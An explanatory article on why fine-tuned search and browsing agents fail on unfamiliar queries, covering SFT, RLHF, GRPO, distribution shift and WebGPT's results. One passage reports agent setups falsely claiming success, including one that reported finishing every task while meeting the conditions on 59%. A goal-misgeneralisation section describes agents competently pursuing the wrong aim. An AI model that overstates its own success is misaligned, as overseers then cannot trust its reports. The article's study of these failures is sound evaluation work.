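# Why fine-tuned language-model agents fail on unfamiliar queries

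## How question-answering and browsing agents are trained

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers adapt a model to a job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower collection of questions, websites or tools. The fine-tuned model often does worse when people use it on questions and websites outside that collection. The developers of WebGPT, a 2021 model that answered questions by browsing the web, reported this problem. Most of the controlled evidence since then comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Explaining the drop in performance requires knowing what the training methods optimise and on which questions.

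Pretraining comes first. Developers train the network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters after each token to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The network learns many facts this way, but pretraining doesn't teach it to answer a question and then stop. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

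### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, with an ordinary program around it that carries out each step and returns the result as text. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for a model connected to a search engine. The prompt tells the model to put any search query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the program pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine and appends the passages it gets back. The model then continues from the longer text, either with another query or with a final answer between a different pair of markers. If it produces neither, the program inserts a sentence saying that the action was not correct, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions.

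For example, the model might be asked which river runs through the city where the astronomer Johannes Kepler died. Its first query might be "Kepler place of death", and the observation might be a passage naming Regensburg. The model then queries "Regensburg river", gets back a passage mentioning the Danube, and gives "Danube" as its final answer.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems in the terms of reinforcement learning. The search engine is part of the environment, and the agent's actions are its queries and its final answer. The state is the model's full input when it acts: the question, its own reasoning, the evidence so far and its earlier actions. Because this input includes search results, an agent given an ordinary question can still reach an unusual state at its second step if the first search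 returns an odd page.

### Training on given outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ that a person or another model has written. Let $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ stand for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement-learning researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy. SFT minimises

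$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. In words: make the given outputs as probable as possible, token by token. As Lambert explains, this is the pretraining loss with the prompt's tokens left out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions.

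For an agent, $y$ contains a demonstrator's queries or clicks as well as the answer, and the method is called behaviour cloning. According to Lin and colleagues, most search agents start with a round of SFT, which teaches the format of the search calls and stabilises the reinforcement learning that follows. SFT gives the model no signal about how its own attempts turn out. It raises the probability of the demonstrated action whether or not the model would have reached the right answer by another route on its own.

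### Training on human comparisons

For many questions nobody can write down the one correct output, yet people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model turns such judgements into a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers collect pairs in which a person preferred one answer, $y_c$, to another, $y_r$, and minimise

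$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_c$. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. As a result, answers to two different prompts may not be equally good even if both score 3.

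Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the policy on its own attempts. The model writes an answer to a training prompt, the answer gets a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

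The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Here it compares the current policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy that moves far enough from the reference can score highly with answers nobody would like. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference but limits how much training can increase the reward.

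When $r$ comes from a reward model trained on human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe made RLHF standard. According to Lambert, it used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Both methods are forms of preference tuning.

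A reward model can also improve answers without further training the policy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to the user's query, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Generating the answers takes $n$ times as much computation. On a new query, the method helps only if at least one of the answers is good and the reward model ranks it first. The reward model was also trained on a limited set of prompts, so it may misjudge answers to unfamiliar queries.

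### Comparing attempts within a group

To adjust the policy, an RL algorithm needs to know whether a reward was better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, gets the expectation from a second network, typically about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed that network. Their group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same question and uses the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of attempt $i$, the number that decides how the update treats it, is

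$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Kepler question and a program gives 1 for "Danube" and 0 for anything else.

| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two searches, answer "Danube" | 1 | +1.73 |
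| 2 | Search finds Regensburg, answer "Regen" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | No search, answer "Rhine" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Search for where Kepler worked, answer "Vltava" | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58. The update makes the text of the first attempt more probable and that of the other three less probable. The rarer outcome in a group is weighted more heavily. If three attempts had succeeded, each success would have received +0.58 and the one failure −1.73.

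The full objective applies these advantages token by token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to raise this ratio above $1+\epsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below $1-\epsilon$ when the advantage is negative, which keeps single updates small. Shao and colleagues drew questions from a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 attempts at each.

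GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whatever that token contributed. *FIPO* (2026) points this out and proposes a finer division of credit. In the table, the second attempt began with a sensible search that found the right city, but the update discourages that search as much as the wrong answer that followed it.

The other property is that the model learns from questions it already gets right some of the time. If all four attempts at a question fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the question contributes nothing to training apart from the KL term. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes this point about its own training runs, which exclude such attempts. Questions far too hard for the starting model (the model before fine-tuning) therefore contribute almost nothing, however many of them the training set contains.

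When an agent uses a search engine, the text of its attempt includes retrieved passages that the model did not write, so it makes no sense to reward the model for them. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved tokens from the training objective. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO averaged 43.1% accuracy over seven question sets with this exclusion and 34.3% without it.

### Human judgement and automatic checking

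None of these algorithms depends on where the reward comes from. In RLHF, the reward comes from people through the reward model. In the Kepler example, it came from a program that compared a string with a stored answer. Lambert and others call the second arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers train many of today's search agents this way. Jin and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the stored answer. They avoided a neural reward model, citing its cost and the sensitivity of large-scale RL to the particular form of the reward. The search agent in *ReSearch* (2025) also learned through GRPO, with no demonstrations of reasoning steps. Lin and colleagues list nine representative reward functions for search agents, which cover answer accuracy, extra searches, retrieval cost and similar quantities, and none involves a person judging an answer.

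A reward model can score an answer incorrectly when the prompt is unlike those it was trained on. Exact match does not have this problem, but it only checks whether the answer matches a stored one. If the stored answer is "Danube", then "the river Danube" may score zero, and the agent earns nothing for good sources or a clear explanation. Exact match also restricts training to questions with a short, known answer, and many of the questions people ask a browsing agent do not have one.

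How well a search agent trained with an exact-match reward handles new questions is evidence about RL with automatic checks. The same findings may also hold for RLHF, since the algorithms overlap, but that needs its own evidence. The quality of RLHF's reward model on new prompts is a separate source of error, which exact-match experiments don't measure.

### An average over the training queries

All of these training objectives are averages over $\mathcal{D}$. SFT averages its loss over prompts for which someone supplied an output, the reward model averages its loss over prompts for which someone compared answers, and RL averages the reward over the prompts used to train the policy. The KL penalty is averaged over the same prompts as the RL reward, so it penalizes drift from the reference model on those prompts but does not directly penalize drift on other queries.

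Training on some queries also changes the model's behaviour on others, because the same parameters compute every answer. An update that makes "Danube" more probable after the Kepler question also shifts the probabilities after a question about tax law, and the objective does not measure that shift. The shift may well be useful. Shao and colleagues ran GRPO only on questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

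Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may also lower accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Jin and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested them on those and five others. Without search, the instruction-tuned model answered 13.4% of Natural Questions correctly before this training, and an SFT model answered 31.8%. On TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, the SFT model scored 35.4%, against 40.8% for the instruction-tuned model. RL, which like SFT optimised an average over the two training sets, took the instruction-tuned model to 53.7% on TriviaQA, again without search. This comparison is loose, because the RL model also reasoned at length before answering and the SFT run may have started from a different version of the model. Whether RL generally carries over to new questions better than imitation is disputed.

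## What makes a query unfamiliar and what counts as a failure

Jin and colleagues treated TriviaQA as a new question set because they had not trained on it, although many of its facts probably appear in pretraining data. A question can also be new because it asks about a person whom no web page mentions, and an everyday question can be new because the website has a new layout. Any of these can lower a score, but how to interpret the drop depends on what was new and which other score is used for comparison.

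### Distribution shift

Statisticians treat a data set as a sample from a probability distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$. In the definition that Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) use in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a shift exists whenever the training and test distributions differ:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x,y), \qquad \text{where } p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

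Either factor, or both, can differ between training and test. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not, so the test has different questions but each question keeps its correct answer. An example is a model trained on questions about astronomers and tested on questions about rivers. Under label shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a different correct output. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Correct outputs can also change over time. "Who is the prime minister?" has a new answer after some elections, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Under full shift, both factors change.

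Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 generalisation experiments from 449 papers, and the vast majority concerned covariate shift. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) also describes covariate shift as a common assumption. The assumption is convenient because training can then, in principle, teach the right behaviour for new inputs. Under label shift, the training examples contradict the test examples, and it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. One remedy is to add the missing context to the input. The correct output again depends only on the input if "mascara review" is placed before the sentence, or a date before the question about the prime minister.

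The inequality holds for almost any two collections of text, so it explains very little by itself. Hupkes and colleagues therefore add a property of interest, $\tau$, and a rule that assigns each example to training or test according to its $\tau$. The property might be the length of a sentence, the date of a document or the version of a website. Calling a query out-of-distribution (OOD) is informative only if one names both this property and the training stage. The stage matters because a fine-tuned model has at least two training distributions. For example, questions about Regensburg may be common in the pretraining text but absent from the fine-tuning set.

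### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

A query can be unfamiliar because it requires a fact that the pretraining text lacked or mentioned too rarely for the model to learn. For example, developers might fine-tune a model on thousands of questions of the form "Where did X die?", and a user might then ask about a parish organist who appears nowhere in the pretraining text. The wording and topic match the fine-tuning data and the model uses no tools, so the missing fact is the only thing that makes the query unfamiliar.

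A query can also differ in form or topic from the fine-tuning data. Suppose the same model is asked for a four-line verse about Kepler's death in Regensburg. It saw the fact and plenty of verse in pretraining, but no fine-tuning example asked for a poem. *Facts in Stats* (2025) separates fact from form in a similar way, using synthetic text. It trains a model on sequences that combine facts with templates, leaves out certain combinations, and tests whether the model can complete a sequence that uses one of them.

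An agent can also face an unfamiliar interface, with new tools, page formats or error messages. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests this in one setting by changing how a single control on a web page is implemented while keeping the prompt and the conditions for success identical. For example, a typed date field might become a pop-up calendar. If an agent's training pages had only typed fields, only the interface of the task would be unfamiliar.

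Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, distinguish missing knowledge from missing fine-tuning data. They say that models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when a query falls outside the pretraining distribution and nonsense when it falls outside the fine-tuning distribution. They call only the first kind of query "unfamiliar". Their experiments also cover only that kind, because the test questions are held out from the same collections that supplied the fine-tuning data. They therefore assume, without testing it, that queries outside the fine-tuning distribution lead to nonsense.

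### A famous person and a redesigned website

Kepler's name appears often in any large language model's training data, but the model may never have learned the answer to "How much did Kepler earn as imperial mathematician?" Kang and colleagues' method handles such cases by scoring each query separately. For short trivia questions, they show the pretrained model a few solved examples, sample 12 answers to the question and count the wrong ones. If all 12 are wrong, the question counts as unfamiliar. This is an imperfect test of whether the model has seen the relevant fact, because it measures whether the model can answer correctly. "How many days did Kepler live?" would also count as unfamiliar if the model had learned his birth and death dates but got the subtraction wrong all 12 times.

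The reverse case is an old question on a redesigned website. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different eras of the web. The facts and the 231 goals are the same in every design, and only the interface changes. Some of the oldest pages have the search box at the bottom, while one modern design uses icons for search controls and shows pop-up advertisements.

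Whether the redesign is covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If $x$ is the question alone, the redesign changes the correct clicks while $x$ stays the same, which looks like label shift. If $x$ also includes the current page, as it does for an agent, the redesign is covariate shift, because the new page is a new input and the correct click on any given page has not changed. The agent could in principle cope, since the page shows where to search.

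This kind of novelty comes in degrees. Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the oldest design only. It completed 23.0% of the tasks on that design and 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% on the next four. On the sixth, a deliberately minimal design, it completed 12.9%, so later designs are not always further from the first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a formula for the degree of novelty in its own artificial tasks, with separate weights for new elements, new operations and new combinations of operations. Nobody has comparable weights for real websites.

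Researchers classify this case differently. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain. They call a move cross-domain when the tools, states or goals differ substantially, as between shopping and mathematics. But for a web agent, going from Amazon to eBay changes the interface, and Ishmam and Marino study that kind of change as a shift. Liu and colleagues add that much of the published evidence for generalisation through RL is in-domain, so a claim that an agent "generalises" needs checking against the tasks used to support it.

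### Difficulty and adversarial wording

A low score on new questions may be due to their unfamiliarity, or only to their being harder. Simple ciphers help separate the two explanations. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same procedure whatever the message, so the message's plausibility should make no difference. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would nevertheless do better on plausible messages, since they learn by predicting probable text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. OpenAI's o1, which was optimised for reasoning, did much better but showed the same pattern in *When a language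 model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), with 92% accuracy on the most probable messages and 47% on the least probable. Both models are now old, but the comparison still shows that unfamiliarity can lower accuracy when the task is no more complicated.

The o1 model also tended to use more tokens on improbable messages, which the paper takes as further evidence that these were harder for it. But if "difficult" means "hard for this model", every unfamiliar query that causes errors is difficult by definition. Distinguishing unfamiliar queries from difficult ones requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on what the model was trained on, such as the number of steps in the task or the score of a model that did train on the new tasks.

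Ishmam and Marino's results allow that second check. On the fifth design, Qwen-3 4B scored 9.7% after fine-tuning on the oldest design and 20.1% after fine-tuning on the fifth. Before this fine-tuning, it scored 22.0% on the oldest design and 18.8% on the fifth. The fifth design is thus slightly harder for this model, by about 3 points, but the 10-point difference between the two fine-tuned versions comes from the pages they trained on.

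A query can be unfamiliar because its difficulty differs from that of the training data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, using other models' answers to estimate difficulty, then trained models on some levels and tested them on others. Generalisation weakened as the gap between training and test levels grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier, so even an easier test set can be OOD.

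A query is adversarial if someone chose or phrased it to cause an error. Such queries are often unfamiliar too, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, as one form of OOD input. But an adversarial query can also be familiar, since a well-known trick question may occur many times in the pretraining text. People who build adversarial test sets look for examples on which models fail, so accuracy on such a set does not estimate accuracy on new questions from ordinary users.

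### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

Some systems fail on new inputs while remaining competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation and contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

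Their formal test compares how probable the agent's path through the game is under two mixtures of policies, one whose policies each pursue some reward and one whose policies have no goal. The case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under the goal-pursuing mixture. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little tuning or a better prompt would be enough to get the model to do the task. Their definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

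They also prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues about arithmetic expressions that each contained exactly two unknown variables. In the dialogues, the model asks the user for the missing values and then computes the result. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before it answered 8. The examples were in the prompt rather than in a fine-tuning set, but the request still differed in form from all of them. The reply was orderly and the arithmetic correct, so Kang and colleagues' term "nonsense" doesn't cover every failure that a new form can produce.

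Suppose a search agent was trained on a site where the first result always held the answer. On a new site that lists advertisements first, it may copy a price from an advertisement, and we could not tell from its success rate alone whether it had trouble reading the page or had learned to trust whatever came first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes two checks in simulated environments that would also apply here. If a policy has learned the suspected substitute goal, it should do well where that goal and the intended one call for the same behaviour, and where they differ, it should still do well by the standard of the substitute. For the search agent, that means high accuracy when the first result is right and consistent copying of the first result when it is wrong. The two explanations will not always be easy to separate, because, as *A Review of the Evidence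 for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out, pursuing the wrong goal in a real setting may itself lead to what looks like a failure of capability.

### Gap, gain and damage

Let $A_0$ and $B_0$ be the starting model's scores on the old tasks (those like the training tasks) and on the new ones, and let $A_1$ and $B_1$ be the scores after fine-tuning. Three measures are easy to confuse:

- The generalisation gap is $A_1 - B_1$.
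- The gain on new tasks is $B_1 - B_0$.
- Damage is $B_0 - B_1$, when that number is positive.

In this invented example, a model scores 40 on old tasks and 30 on new ones before fine-tuning, which then has one of two outcomes.

| Invented example | Old tasks | New tasks | Gap | Change on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 30 | 10 | – |
| Outcome 1 | 80 | 32 | 48 | +2 |
| Outcome 2 | 80 | 20 | 60 | −10 |

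The gap widens in both outcomes, but only outcome 2 involves damage. A user with new tasks would be slightly better off with the fine-tuned model in outcome 1 and clearly better off with the starting model in outcome 2. The arithmetic behind this is short:

$$(A_1-B_1)-(A_0-B_0)=(A_1-A_0)-(B_1-B_0).$$

The gap grows whenever fine-tuning helps more on the old tasks than on the new ones, even if it helps on both.

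Real results show the same thing. Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned three small open models to imitate a stronger agent on the oldest design. The table gives the models' success rates on that design and on the fifth, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Oldest design | Fifth design | Gap after | Change on fifth design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 22.0 → 23.0 | 18.8 → 9.7 | 13.3 | −9.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.4 → 18.1 | 0.8 → 7.1 | 11.0 | +6.3 |
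| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 29.1 → 14.6 | 24.9 → 9.7 | 4.9 | −15.2 |

The first two models end with similar gaps, but fine-tuning halved one model's score on the fifth design and raised the other's. Fine-tuning damaged Qwen-3 4B Thinking the most, yet this model has the smallest gap and would rank first of the three by that measure, because its score also fell on the design it was trained on.

Llama's result is weak evidence that fine-tuning does no harm, because its score started at 0.8% and could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored near zero in two of their four environments. They gave it 20 steps of RL in one of these, a simulated shop, where it reached 34.4%, and used SFT on expert demonstrations for the other, a simulated laboratory. This preparation makes a later drop in score measurable. But if later RL on puzzles lowers the model's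 score in the shop, the drop shows damage to a trained skill rather than failure on an unfamiliar task.

All three measures also depend on scoring success correctly. Emelyanov and colleagues check each task against the web page's own log of events and compare the result with the agent's report. Among 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the largest difference was 41 percentage points, for a combination that reported finishing every task but met the conditions on 59% of them. If agents falsely claim success more often on unfamiliar pages, a score based on their own reports will understate the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pages.

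### Leaked questions and unpublished training data

BrowseComp is a widely used set of hard questions for browsing agents, with short answers that are easy to check. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* that its questions and answers increasingly turn up in papers, leaderboards and logs. Once a question and its answer enter a model's training text, the question may be familiar even if it looks nothing like the fine-tuning set, and the model may answer it correctly from memory. A browsing agent can also find the leaked answer during the test by searching for the words of the question.

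The effect of leakage on the measures depends on where it happens. If "new" questions leak into the fine-tuning data, they raise $B_1$ but not $B_0$, so the gain on new tasks looks larger than it is. If they leak into the pretraining data, they can raise both scores and make the gap look smaller. Fine-tuning may then disturb the memorised answers, and the resulting drop in score would look like damage to a general skill even though the model had lost only some recall.

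Pretraining complicates the idea of a shift even when no test answers have leaked into the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that a pretrained model's drop on a test set may reflect how far the test set is from all of the model's training data, including the pretraining data, and not just from the later data. Training a model from scratch on known data avoids this problem but becomes much more expensive as the model gets larger. *At the Edge of Understanding* does this on a small scale. The researchers trained a character-level model on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4, and then introduced single typing errors into a chosen share of the words. The original stories should contain essentially no such errors, so the researchers can say that the altered text is OOD and control how much of it is.

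Outsiders cannot compare a query with a closed model's training data, because the developer does not publish it. Even with access, it is hard to establish what such large corpora lack, as *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes. Hupkes and colleagues call a shift "assumed" when researchers claim that training and test data differ without verifying it. The share of experiments with assumed shifts had risen in the years before their review, and they suspect that the main reason is the use of large, often unpublished training corpora.

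An outsider can test a model with questions about events after the model's release. It cannot have learned the answers in training, though the form of the questions may be familiar. An outsider can also change a single feature of a task, as Emelyanov and colleagues do, and report how much the score changes. This measures sensitivity to the change, and it doesn't require knowing whether the altered version was in the training data. Gain and damage are harder to measure because they require the starting model's score on the new tasks, which an outsider cannot get without running that model.

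## Browsing agents on new questions and websites

OpenAI built WebGPT in 2021 by fine-tuning its GPT-3 models to answer questions with a text-only web browser. On the kind of question that made up most of its training data, human judges slightly preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser. It did worse than people on questions built around common misconceptions. Its developers suspected that distribution shift was partly responsible, but their evidence doesn't rule out other explanations. Researchers have published scores for some agents from 2025 and 2026 on several question sets before and after fine-tuning, which show how much fine-tuning improved or worsened performance on each set.

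### WebGPT's browser and training data

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues describe an agent that received a written summary of the browser's state at each step. The summary contained the question, the passages quoted so far, the past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. The model then had to produce one command, which could send a query to Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase in the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back or end the session. Any other text was invalid and used up one of the permitted actions with no other effect. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model had no memory of earlier steps beyond the summary.

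When the model quoted a passage, the program stored it with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model received the question and its stored quotations and wrote an answer with references. It could also end the session by labelling the question nonsense or controversial, in which case it wrote no answer. It had no command for reporting that the search had failed to settle the question. The browser removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question, to stop the model from copying existing answers.

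A pretrained model has not learned these commands, so contractors demonstrated them. They recorded 6,209 question-answering sessions of about 15 minutes each and compared 21,548 pairs of answers written by models. ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a collection of open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, supplied the questions for 92% of the demonstrations and 98% of the comparisons. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, supplied 143 demonstrations and 134 comparisons. The rest included school science questions and requests to fact-check an answer.

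In the comparisons, the contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were and judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They did not have to research the claims independently, which would have been slow and subjective. The reward model therefore learned from judgements of support that depended on how well the contractors recognised a bad source.

The best version of WebGPT, with 175 billion parameters, learned to browse by behaviour cloning and then used best-of-64 sampling, in which a reward model trained on human feedback picked one of 64 answers. Judges preferred the picked answers to single answers from the same cloned model 68% of the time. With RL against the same reward model, they preferred the new answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time, and combining RL with best-of-$n$ sampling added little. The main results therefore come from a policy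 that only imitated demonstrations, and human feedback affected only which of its answers was chosen. Both the policy and the reward model had learned almost entirely from ELI5 questions.

### Results on ELI5, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

On new ELI5 questions, judges preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half. New judges preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and gave the judges only brief instructions.

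Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TriviaQA, which has a different form of question. WebGPT writes paragraphs and TriviaQA requires a name or a phrase, so they fine-tuned a separate GPT-3 model on 256 TriviaQA questions to extract a short answer from WebGPT's output. For comparison, they fine-tuned another GPT-3 model in the same way but without WebGPT's output. The table also includes UnitedQA-E, a specialised question-answering system of the time, and divides the questions by whether they, or their answers, also occur in TriviaQA's training set.

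| TriviaQA questions (exact match, %) | GPT-3 | GPT-3 with WebGPT | UnitedQA-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Question also in training set | 75.9 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Only the answer in training set | 61.6 | 73.2 | 70.6 |
| Neither in training set | 39.0 | 52.4 | 44.3 |

WebGPT's output helped in every row, with the largest gain, 13.4 points, on questions with no overlap. UnitedQA-E did slightly better than WebGPT on repeated questions and clearly worse on those without overlap. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is because WebGPT had trained on far fewer TriviaQA questions. WebGPT also had the live web, while UnitedQA-E had a fixed collection of documents. Still, an agent trained mostly to write long explanations was useful for short factual questions, even without best-of-64 sampling.

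TruthfulQA consists of short questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Each answer is scored on whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The best WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which is below human performance. Every size of WebGPT scored higher than every size of GPT-3 on both measures.

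Some of the errors came from bad sources. When asked "If you dream of doing something and make a wish, will you succeed?", WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, and they do not report how often WebGPT relied on such sources.

WebGPT also nearly always attempted an answer, whereas GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged it to be helpful, answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. That reply could count as truthful without any knowledge of the topic, yet WebGPT still scored higher for truthfulness.

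In another small test, the researchers collected 64 answers from the cloned model to "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. When asked specifically about a Vietnamese wedding, the model usually described one. The model thus defaulted to an American wedding when the question did not specify a culture.

### Other explanations for the TruthfulQA result

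Nakano and colleagues hypothesized that WebGPT quoted unreliable sources on TruthfulQA because the questions differed from the ELI5 questions it was trained on. OpenAI's announcement of the model described TruthfulQA as a test of robustness to out-of-distribution questions, and attributed part of the gap between the model and humans to its use of unreliable sources. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports an experiment that varied the training questions.

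The published scores cannot be subtracted to give a generalisation gap, because they measure different things. The ELI5 score is the rate at which WebGPT's answers were preferred over another answer, and the TruthfulQA score is the share of its answers that were true. The scores also show no sign that fine-tuning did harm, since WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the new question set. The result that needs explaining is that WebGPT matched people on ELI5 but fell short of them on TruthfulQA.

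Alternatively, TruthfulQA may be harder for anyone who relies on a search engine. A query about wishes coming true is likely to return pages by people who believe in them, unlike a query about how magnets work. An agent that chose its sources the same way on both sets could therefore quote more bad pages on TruthfulQA. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering for some of WebGPT's truthfulness, but this filtering may help less on topics where misconceptions are popular.

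In a small experiment, they also wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. "When did the moon landing happen?" is neutral, and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" is affirming. The affirming questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often at all three model sizes, though 60 questions were too few for a firm conclusion. Since the three versions shared a topic, the wording probably matters too. But the experiment doesn't show whether affirming questions are harder in general or only unfamiliar to a model trained on ELI5.

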